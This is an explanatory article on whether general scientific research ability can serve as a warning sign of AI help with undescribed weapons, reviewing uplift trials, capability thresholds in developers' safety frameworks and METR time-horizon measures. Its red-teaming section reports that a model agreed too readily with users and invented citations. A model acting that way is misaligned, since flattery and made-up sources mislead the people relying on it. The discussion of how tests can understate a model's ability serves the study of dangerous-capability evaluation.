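# General scientific research capability as a warning sign of AI help with unknown weapons

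## The problem of testing for a weapon nobody has described

In discussions of AI risk, general scientific research capability means an AI system's ability to do a researcher's work, which includes framing a question, planning and running a study, dealing with problems and producing a new result. The companies that build the most capable AI models test whether they can help with chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, but those tests start from a weapon or method of attack that somebody can already describe. A model might also help someone make a weapon that nobody has described. No direct test for that exists, so some analysts and funders propose monitoring research ability itself, reasoning that new weapons come out of research.

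A *specified threat* is a weapon or attack route that assessors can name and build a test for. An *unspecified threat* is one that no assessor has yet described, even if a hostile laboratory has found it and kept it secret. For both kinds, assessors want to measure *uplift*, which is how much more a person or group can achieve with an AI system than without it.

### How assessors test for a known weapon

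Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, drew the usual order of work from developers' published safety plans. With some detail from other guides, it runs like this:

1. Assessors name the harm and the people who might cause it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the standard term for this, threat modelling, and suggests dividing threats by attacker or target. A novice and a state laboratory pose different threats even if the weapon is the same.
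2. They break the path to that harm into the steps the attacker would have to complete.
3. They look for the hardest steps. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno, compares the attacker's resources to a ladder. Each attacker arrives with some rungs already in place (money, staff, materials, know-how), and the assessor asks which missing rungs the model supplies.
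4. They test whether the model helps with those steps. Nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon, so assessors use proxy tasks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) defines these as concrete, feasible tasks on which performance goes along with performance on the ability of real concern. To measure uplift directly, they give one group the model and withhold it from another.
5. They compare the result with a *capability threshold*, a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are due.

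Test results can depend on which step assessors choose to test. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. Assessors could test protocol writing and laboratory work only because someone had already described the steps involved.

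### Where the routine breaks

Evaluators cannot complete the naming step for an unspecified threat. Without a named harm, they cannot break the path to it into steps, find the hardest step, or check whether a proxy task resembles the real task. Some developers have written thresholds that mention novel weapons, but nobody can measure directly whether a model has crossed them.

Barnett and Thiergart list complete threat modelling first among the assumptions a safety argument needs. They think assessors might justify this assumption for human misuse if they could be confident of finding every route an attacker could find. They are less hopeful about cases where the AI system itself might notice routes that people miss. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), adds that assessors sometimes train a model further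 on a dangerous task to bring out its full ability, but an unknown threat provides no examples to train on. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that benchmarks and evaluations miss risks from the use of AI in new domains and for new tasks.

One partial solution is to test models on a threat that people have only recently described. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, used mirror biology, the study of organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. A 299-page technical report on its dangers appeared on 12 December 2024. Models trained before then had not seen the report, so it could be used to check whether they would reach its conclusions themselves. This is probably as close as anyone can come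 to a direct test, but human experts must find the threat first, and the test no longer works on models trained on the published report. The same paper reports that there are almost no cases that demand world-class expertise, can be marked clearly and are safe to disclose.

### The proposal

When people cannot measure what worries them, they often track a *proxy indicator*, something else that should change with it. A *research proxy* is a proxy indicator based on general scientific research capability. The argument for using one is that somebody has to invent a novel weapon before anybody can use it, and invention is research. By this argument, a system that cannot do research cannot invent a novel weapon, and it gets closer to being able to as its research ability improves.

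In a call for proposals with an April 2025 deadline, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, described skill at AI research and development as a useful proxy for skill at other kinds of research, such as biology, chemistry and weapons development. The foundation expected ability to show first in AI research because the work gives quick feedback and requires little physical work, and because developers have commercial reasons to train for it. Karnofsky (2024) had made much the same argument in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He disclosed there that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The foundation's list of priorities draws on his, so the two sources are not independent.

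But the foundation also said it generally prefers tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of broader precursors, and it listed as an open question how well simple capability measures predict complex abilities. So even a funder that likes the research proxy treats it as a fallback for when a specific test isn't possible.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Weak general research ability is strong evidence that an AI model can't help develop an unknown weapon. Strong research ability is much weaker evidence of danger, because a model can be good at research and still probably be unable to help develop such a weapon.

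Concluding from a low research score that a model is safe assumes that research ability is *necessary* for inventing a weapon, while concluding from a high score that it is dangerous assumes that research ability is *sufficient*, or nearly so. It isn't sufficient, because somebody also has to want the weapon, know enough about the right field, obtain materials and make the weapon work. CSIS calls a skill dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, and nobody knows what the constraints are when the threat is unspecified. A high research score therefore doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous. How much concern it should raise depends partly on the base rate, the share of all tested models that are dangerous.

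That makes the reassuring inference logically much the stronger of the two, but it has a practical weakness. It starts from a claim that the model *cannot* do something, and tests are bad at establishing that, because a model that fails a task may only have needed better prompting or tools. In a cybersecurity example from Barnett and Thiergart, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in the original test. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes more generally that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

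The inference is sound when a model falls short by a wide margin. Karnofsky observed that a model that does badly even on easy tests is far from dangerous under most readings of the threshold, but that easy tests will stop being reassuring as models improve. This has largely happened for leading models, at least with specified biological and chemical threats. CSIS cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that such models had exceeded expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. If models also start doing well on general research tests, those tests will lose their most dependable use, which is showing that a model is far from dangerous, just as models become more worrying.

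A model can also help with an unknown weapon without being capable of general scientific research. A scientist might bring the new idea and need the model only for a routine calculation. Or the system might be narrow. CSIS describes work from 2026 in which researchers used language models trained on genomes to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesized and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. This took experts, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, and nothing in it suggests a novice could repeat it. But a genome model would presumably score close to zero on a test of planning a research project, and it still helped produce something new. A low score on general research is therefore good evidence that a system will not invent a weapon by itself, but weaker evidence about what a skilled person could do with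 it.

A warning is useful only if it comes early, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that a precursor ability and the dangerous ability may arrive together if some third factor drives both. A general improvement in reasoning could easily be such a factor.

### What assessors would watch

"Research ability" is too broad to put a single number on, and the proposal divides it into three parts.

*Autonomous research skill* is the ability to carry a project from question to result with little human guidance. It includes both the dull and the clever parts of research, such as noticing that an experiment has failed and working out why.

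*Cross-domain problem solving* is the ability to combine knowledge from fields that few people master together. Mirror biology shows why it might matter, since it draws on biochemistry, immunology, ecology, evolutionary theory and other fields.

*Laboratory competence* is the ability to plan physical experiments and direct instruments or people to carry them out. An AI that lacks it needs a human who has it to put a new idea into practice.

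The main objection is that all three are also what people want from AI in medicine, energy and materials science. According to *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), sorting military from civilian uses becomes very difficult in principle as models become more general. A research proxy treats growth in the most general ability there is as a warning, so it would give the same warning for a system helping to develop a vaccine as for one helping to develop a weapon. Its defenders can answer that the signal need only tell assessors when to look harder, but that works only if assessors have something more specific to look for.

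### Fission, 1938 and 1939

Nuclear fission is a good historical case because basic research opened a route to a weapon after someone looking for that route had missed it. In 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw that an element that released more than one neutron for each neutron it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction and perhaps make an atomic bomb possible. He did not know which element would do this, wrongly suspected beryllium, and found little support for a research programme, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history.

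Szilard told the rest in reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*. In 1938 he tried indium, found that it would not work, and gave up. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the idea. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists who had not set out to make a weapon, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The uranium nucleus had split. Szilard heard the news in early January 1939 and realized at once that the fragments should give off neutrons. On 3 March, eight weeks after Hahn and Strassmann published, he and Walter Zinn saw those neutrons in an experiment that took one afternoon, using radium Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000. By 2 August Albert Einstein had signed a letter about it to President Roosevelt.

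Someone tracking general progress in physics in the 1930s would have seen a field moving very fast, with the neutron discovered in 1932 and artificial radioactivity in 1934. They could reasonably have said that it might produce something of great consequence. They could also have ruled out places with no neutron sources or radiochemists, which were not going to discover fission. But they could not have known that the discovery would involve uranium or that it would come in 1938. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had split uranium in 1934 without recognizing it. The observer's measure of progress would have been high for most of the decade and would hardly have changed in the month fission was discovered. It also could not have distinguished progress toward a bomb from progress toward a power station, because the same discovery led to both.

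A single case, chosen because it ended in a weapon, cannot show how often a burst of good research leads to no weapon. It does show how an unspecified threat became a specific one. That took a particular result and a specialist who already had the right question in mind, and even then the specialists disagreed about how seriously to take the threat. Fermi, by then at Columbia University, called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi pressed him for a figure, he said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote when the outcome may be death. Szilard recalled that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking every precaution.

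## Where research capability already counts in safety frameworks

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to tests and safeguards. In its framework, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a threshold for automated research itself and also uses broad research tests as evidence when deciding whether a model could help with a novel weapon. Both became harder to apply during 2026 as the models improved.

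### A threshold for research itself

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) described it as a comprehensive rewrite. The policy has four thresholds: one for known chemical and biological weapons, one for novel ones, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for automated research and development (R&D) "in key domains". For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone.

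Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has an R&D threshold for AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in key domains. A domain is key if fast progress in it could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. Examples include energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. As written, the threshold therefore covers unspecified threats as well as specified ones.

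In practice Anthropic tests only AI research. It says that AI research probably suits current systems' strengths and is easier to assess than other domains, and that automated AI research could by itself speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats would develop very quickly. This research proxy works a little differently from the one proposed by Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy, who expected a model that is good at AI research to be good at other research too. Anthropic mainly worries that such a model would help build successors that are good at everything, which could happen even if skill at AI research predicted very little about the same model's skill at biology.

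Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also meets the threshold if there is "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate, and automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

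The policy gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If a developer triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, it makes a ninefold gain. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so an 81-fold gain in one year means the rate of progress has doubled. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

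Anthropic has tightened this definition since February, making the threshold harder to meet. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified faster progress, compared with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. By version 3.4, the new rate also had to be double the fastest that Anthropic had sustained over at least three model generations without such help. The trend also had to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the earlier text required only that it could.

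METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As of October 2026, it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If they were right, productivity can rise much more than the pace of progress. METR's estimate is just under the policy's factor of two, but the confidence interval extends well below and above two. METR's baseline, the rate before October 2025, also differs slightly from the policy's.

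On the same day, 5 November, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic amended its stock-market prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the amendment, in the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements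 can be true, because the system card covers a single model while the filing is about where the research is going.

If METR's suspicion about July is right, Anthropic recognized the crossing almost four months late, even though its definition allows it to act on expected progress. Although the threshold names weapons development, all of this evidence came from AI research. An assessor would have learned almost nothing from it about whether Claude could help design a new pathogen, a question for which Anthropic has a separate threshold.

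### How the novel-weapons threshold changed

Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for the ability to give significant help with *known* chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 is its threshold for *novel* weapons. Anthropic already treats its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, so the open question for each new model is whether it reaches CB-2.

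In versions 3.0 and 3.1, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help threat actors" create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The example of a threat actor was a moderately resourced team that already had expert support. The weapons had to be capable of far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 caused.

Version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, changed the CB-2 threshold. A model now reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would have to enable that team to carry a project from design to deployment when it would otherwise have needed to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists (the policy suggests "hundreds"). The policy compares this team with one that has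 only the best AI models of 2023. The required damage is now comparable to COVID-19's or worse.

Anthropic wrote in its log that the change was meant to track the threat of concern better. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms, records that Anthropic described the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. That description is hard to accept in full, because the damage requirement became easier to meet while the requirement on the model's ability seems to have become harder. For example, a model that lets a group of specialists work twice as fast but cannot replace any of them could have met the old ability requirement, because it helps them significantly, but it doesn't meet the new one.

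The new wording also ties CB-2 more closely to research ability, because a model that could stand in for one of a few hundred leading scientists would have to be able to do their work. But CB-2 remains a threshold for a dangerous outcome, and Anthropic still has to decide which tests are relevant to it.

### What Anthropic tested in February 2026

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows the choice of tests most clearly. It applied the earlier wording to Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time. Anthropic compared the help a capable enough model might give a weapons programme to that of a team of world-class experts assisting with hypotheses, design and repeated improvement. It focused mainly on moderately well-resourced programmes and treated smaller groups and individuals as a later concern.

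Anthropic conceded that this threat is "inherently difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations". It had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most and offered its results only as general indications of potential risk.

| Test | The task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology | Answer questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, about engineering harmless biological agents in creative ways | 0.603, against 0.14 for people with PhDs |
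| Short computational biology tasks | Complete multi-step analysis and engineering tasks on a computer, using specialist tools and databases | Above the lower threshold on all 6 tasks and above the upper threshold on 3 |
| Bioinformatics | Get from raw DNA or RNA sequencing data to answers to biological questions | 0.732, against 0.623 for human experts on the same questions (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| BioMysteryBench | Solve difficult analytical problems that mix computation with biological reasoning | 0.615, against a human baseline of 0.573 |
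| Virology uplift trial | PhD-level experts work out a protocol for a challenging virus | 5.6 critical failures on average, where 1.8 or more counted as ruling out the danger |
| Creative biology uplift trial | PhD-level experts write detailed reports on novel biological workflows | Some experts found some reports concerning, but no report concerned all of them |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists spend two days exploring weapon ideas with the model to see how much it would help | Useful for speed and breadth, but not consistently original |

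The first four test the model alone, and it did well on all of them. BioMysteryBench comes closest to a pure proxy for research capability. Its problems come from beneficial computational biology, and Anthropic included it because it helps show how much the model could speed up scientific research in general. The model narrowly beat the human baseline, by about four percentage points.

The bioinformatics test has a wider margin, about 11 points, but is less demanding. Its workflows come from published papers, so a model can score well by carrying out analyses that scientists already know how to do. Anthropic treated the test as a sign of how much a model might speed up biological R&D and did not tie it to weapons. It had not run the test on Opus 4.6 and used the result from the previous model, Opus 4.5. Based on that result, it could not rule out that Claude performs at or above the level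 of human experts.

The model's score on creative biology was more than four times that of people with PhDs. Anthropic called the test a weak signal because it was unclear how scores related to the company's threshold. The human score of 0.14 also makes the comparison hard to interpret, because the questions may cover so many specialities that no single biologist can answer most of them. If so, a model trained on all the literature would have a large advantage on the test, but that advantage might shrink in a real project, where a team can divide the work among specialists.

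### Why Anthropic still judged the risk low

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not substantially help well-resourced groups cause a catastrophe with a novel weapon, or enable novices to do such difficult work. It rated this risk "low", with substantial uncertainty. That was higher than its ratings for the other three kinds of catastrophic risk in the report, which were "very low" or "very low but not negligible". Anthropic also relied more on general tests for the novel-weapon threat than for the others.

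The case for low risk came from the tests that involved people. In the virology trial, Anthropic had decided in advance that an average of 1.8 or more critical failures would rule out the help it was worried about, and experts using the model averaged about three times that many. This is the clearest numerical evidence of low risk in the set, but it concerns a virus that has already been described. Anthropic believes novel weapons are substantially harder to develop than known ones. If so, it is reasonable to infer that the model would not get experts through the harder task, as long as experts using it keep failing at the easier one.

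The red-teamers addressed novelty more directly. They agreed that the model summarized literature well and produced many ideas quickly. But it did not consistently offer insights beyond the published science. It also agreed too readily with users, was overconfident, invented citations and had trouble telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. A test with fixed, answerable questions would mostly fail to detect that last weakness, because the question writers have already chosen what is worth asking, and that choice is a large part of a real search for something new.

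This explains how a model could beat human baselines on several broad tests and still look unlikely to invent a weapon. But the explanation depends on a small amount of qualitative evidence. Two days of conversation cannot show what a patient team could do in a year. Some experts in the creative biology trial also found some of the reports concerning. Anthropic noted that it had removed some training data to reduce dangerous abilities, and that a sophisticated group with a stolen copy of the model could plausibly undo this with further training.

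Anthropic also thought the threat improbable for reasons unrelated to Claude. Someone would have to try to develop such a weapon in violation of international agreements, succeed, and then release it deliberately or by accident. Anthropic found each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. In its final rating, though, it cited only the models' limited capabilities.

At that point Anthropic's only precaution specific to novel weapons was to keep monitoring capabilities. It had not extended its strongest filters to cover novel weapons, partly because doing so might hinder beneficial biology.

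### The CB-2 finding from June to November

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Those words are very close to the CB-2 definition that Anthropic had replaced on 26 May, which covered models that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Mythos 5 might have met that definition, depending on how much damage the weapons could do, but it did not meet the new one. There is a fair argument for the change, since many ordinary research tools help experts significantly, and a threshold that included them all would be of little use. But a reader who sees only "CB-2 not crossed" in February and again in June would not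 know that the definition had changed in between. Anthropic added protective measures for novel weapons anyway, as *do ai biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out.

That summer, Anthropic ruled out the automated R&D threshold for Claude Sonnet 5, largely because the model was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This use of broad tests is sensible and takes little effort, but the conclusion can be no more reliable than the finding for Mythos 5. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It described the model as comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research ability and not close to replacing Anthropic's own researchers.

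On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1. It gave direct access only to vetted people and organisations, and offered the general public a version called Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic again found CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they were unhappy with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied mostly on experts who had worked with the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance lacking. Some of these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, the result could depend on who was invited. The reviewers also doubted that such exercises could keep pace with new models, and they knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since late May.

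The reviewers suspected that one of the existing automated tests, on modeling and designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and an allowance of one million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A million tokens cost about $50, and the reviewers put the pay of suitable human specialists at roughly $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems with more computation, so the reviewers wanted Anthropic to raise the allowance or show how the score changes with it. If the score kept rising with the allowance, the test would not yet have measured the limit of the model's ability.

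Their third complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic appeared to have checked the chemical and biological findings before release. Anthropic had given outside organisations a near-final version of the model to test for other dangers, including autonomous behaviour. An outside check matters more when a finding depends on the judgement of a few experts the developer chose than when anyone could mark the test.

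Anthropic's latest finding, for Claude Mythos 5.2 (released on 9 November 2026), was again that the model did not reach CB-2. The blogger thezvi quotes the main results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had 16 hours to complete one of two research scenarios, one involving bacteriophages and the other rare-earth elements. Both look like harmless stand-ins for weapons work. In the first scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model.

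The gain in speed appears large, although those figures come from participants' impressions and graders' guesses. The quality was less impressive. No report on any model so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 still cited papers that were only superficially relevant, and it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic described it as highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The red-teamers had said something similar about Opus 4.6 in February.

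Meanwhile, the evidence of general research ability kept growing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the model solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but if they are even roughly right, using general research ability as a proxy would have given a strong signal on the same day that Anthropic's closer examination came out negative.

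The blogger agreed with the CB-2 decision but called such judgements "a function of vibes", and wanted Anthropic to say what score would have triggered the threshold. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His complaint about the missing score also applies to most of the broad tests in the February report. Anthropic compared the scores on BioMysteryBench and the creative biology questions with human baselines, but didn't say what score on either would have changed its decision. The virology trial did have such a score, which is a large part of why its result was more informative.

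### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for biological and chemical danger. A model reaches the higher level, Critical, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

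Both clauses describe a dangerous outcome rather than using research capability as a proxy for one. A model that ran full experimental cycles only on harmless organisms would not meet the second. But safe tests for these abilities have to use harmless work, so OpenAI's evidence is likely to include general research performance even though the clauses do not mention it. OpenAI also had thresholds for AI research, in a separate category called AI self-improvement. A model reached the lower one if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and the upper one if it could fully automate AI research. In that category, OpenAI was concerned that AI progress could outrun safety measures, and it did not use the results as an indicator of weapons help.

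The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had a separate level for models that greatly improve an expert's ability to develop novel biological threats. By the third version, in September 2025, that level was gone, and a single level covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached this level if it gave people with low to medium resources enough uplift, in a set of reference scenarios, to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Assessors have to describe a scenario before they can use it, so this level suits specified threats much better than unspecified ones. Google DeepMind also had thresholds for accelerating and automating AI research but, like OpenAI, did not use them to judge weapons help, and its framework did not use research capability as a proxy for help with novel weapons. Both companies revise these documents,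 so the 2025 wording may no longer be current.

Developers of general-purpose AI models can voluntarily follow the European Union's July 2025 code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four kinds of large-scale risk, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. This risk includes increasing an attack's potential impact as well as making one easier, so it would cover a novel weapon. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the code lists model capabilities to consider when they do, such as automating AI research, planning over long periods, using tools and controlling physical systems.

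That list includes several parts of a research proxy, but the code does not combine them into one. It sets no level of research ability at which a developer must act, and it leaves signatories to define their own risk tiers. A company could comply with the code whether or not it used research ability as a warning sign for unknown weapons.

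## Measuring autonomous research skill

Nearly all measurements of how well AI systems do research on their own come from tests in AI research. These measurements can be a warning sign of AI help with unknown chemical or biological weapons only if skill at AI research predicts skill in other sciences.

### Why AI research might come first

Karnofsky, who has disclosed ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, expected AI research to come first because developers train for it, it gives fast feedback and it needs little physical work. He worried mainly that automated AI research would let AI systems speed up their own development, but he thought testing for it could deserve priority even without that risk.

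He added that tests of AI research may be easier to design and would also show whether AI systems working together can handle long projects in which things go wrong. He therefore proposed a threshold for automated research in AI and left out the many other fields in which it could be dangerous. He thought some of those, such as robotics and surveillance, might eventually need their own thresholds.

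An ability that arrives before others is a useful warning only if the gap is long enough to act in and short enough that people still believe the warning. Karnofsky gave no estimate of the gap, and his three reasons make it hard to expect a short or predictable one. Much of biology has none of AI research's advantages and could lag years behind it.

### How well the reasons hold up

There is some evidence that AI research benefits from AI help earlier than other fields. Anthropic studied 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026. *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that AI and machine-learning researchers make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but accounted for 15.2% of research sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Collecting data takes up 28.6% of researchers' working time but only about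 12% of their sessions. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they reflect where scientists find the model useful, which may differ from what it could do if they tried it on other work.

A developer can also limit a model's abilities. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that they could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. An outside assessor who judged the model's general scientific ability by the public version's AI research scores might badly underestimate what it could do in other sciences.

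Small AI experiments give fast feedback, but research as a whole does not. Karnofsky noted that many important research tasks might take months, which makes it hard to test models on them. This matters even more in slower sciences, because a scientist gets fewer chances to recover from a badly chosen experiment. A model that succeeds by trying hundreds of things in an afternoon may not be good at choosing which experiment is worth six months of work.

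*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes software agents, which need never interact with the physical world, from self-driving laboratories, which choose and run physical experiments. Adam, a robot that King and colleagues described in 2004 and 2009, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them in the laboratory and made new discoveries, though it had no skill at AI research. Adam was a narrow system, so it doesn't refute Karnofsky's claim about general models, but it shows that automated discovery in biology can come before automated AI research.

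The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers government tests of general models released up to October 2025. By mid-2025, the best models succeeded more than 40% of the time on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, up from under 5% in late 2023. They still struggled to design plasmids, the rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, from start to finish. Karnofsky expected progress in this order. But at the beginning of 2024, when models could do hardly any of the hour-long software tasks, they had already outperformed biologists with PhDs on open-ended biology questions. Answering questions falls far short of doing research, but it can be enough help for someone who already has an idea. An assessor who waited for models to become good at AI research before looking closely at biology would therefore have started late.

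### Time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results. It has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays professionals with about five years' experience to try the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the task takes people. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is calculated the same way and is shorter.

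A model with a two-hour horizon can reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and always failed about a third. Its results on the rest varied from run to run.

Horizons have grown very fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for the best models of the time and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) estimated a doubling every 89 days since 2024 when it released its current set of tasks in January. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

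An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has the longest time horizon so far, which METR added to its chart in May 2026 at 16 hours or more. A time horizon describes how long a task would take a person, and METR notes that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Anthropic made a common mistake when it wrote that the model "could work for" at least 16 hours.

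METR's tasks are cleaner than real research because they come with clear instructions, require no background knowledge of the project, and have results that a program can check. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Someone else has also already chosen the problem, so a long time horizon is weak evidence that a model can find a worthwhile research question, though it is good evidence that the model can keep a well-defined job on track.

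METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to tasks such as self-driving and operating a computer, often with less robust data. It found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different absolute levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a horizon measured in software can't simply be applied to biology.

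### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. Raj describes the method in *AI is now building AI*. Anthropic rates research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. For more than 90% of the work, it did at least large chunks under close human direction. It did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

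Anthropic reported all of these numbers about itself. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), the company acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

Even if the ratings are accurate, the index measures the share of work Claude leads rather than its ability. That share could rise because Claude got better, because staff came to trust it with more, or because they built better tools around it. If the work Claude leads is mostly writing and running code, the 26% figure mainly measures engineering. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of the tasks that make up AI research, which would let companies report "writing experiment code" separately from "deciding what experiment to run next". The second figure would be a much better proxy for research capability than the combined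 one.

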